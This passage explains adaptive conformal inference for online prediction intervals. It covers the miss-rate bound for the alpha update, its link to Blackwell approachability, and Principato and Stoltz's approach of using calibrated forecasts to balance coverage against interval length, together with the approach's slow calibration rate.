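where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Adding up these changes shows that the share of misses differs from 10% by (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(ηT). The αₜ stay between −η and 1 + η, because the interval covers everything when αₜ is below 0 and nothing when it is above 1. With η = 0.01 and α₁ = 0.1, the difference is below 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, whatever the data. This is gradient equilibrium for a one-dimensional problem, and by the equivalence that Lee and colleagues proved, it is also an approachability problem.

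Coverage alone is a weak goal, because a forecaster can reach 90% by giving the widest possible interval in nine rounds out of ten and an empty one in the tenth. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) therefore uses a vector payoff that records both misses and interval length. The saved errors make the game finite. With 99 of them, the forecaster has 101 possible intervals. Two outcomes are equivalent if the narrowest interval containing them is the same, so the opponent has 100 choices.

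If the player knew the probabilities of these 100 choices, they could compute the intervals with 90% coverage that are shortest on average. Principato and Stoltz replace this knowledge with calibrated forecasts of the opponent's choices and respond to each forecast as if it were true. The coverage then approaches 90% for any data. The interval length adapts to the data, and when the order of the data carries no information, the player gets the efficiency appropriate to that case without having to know that it applies. They cite a 2026 result that no useful guarantee on length is possible against an unrestricted opponent. Between these two cases, the guarantee depends on how much the opponent's probabilities vary.

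The main drawback is the calibrated forecaster, which has to predict a distribution over 100 outcomes. At the rate Mannor and Stoltz proved, the calibration error would shrink like T^(−1/101), too slowly for practical use. Principato and Stoltz also analyse a less demanding version that uses a fixed grid of forecasts but leaves a small permanent error.
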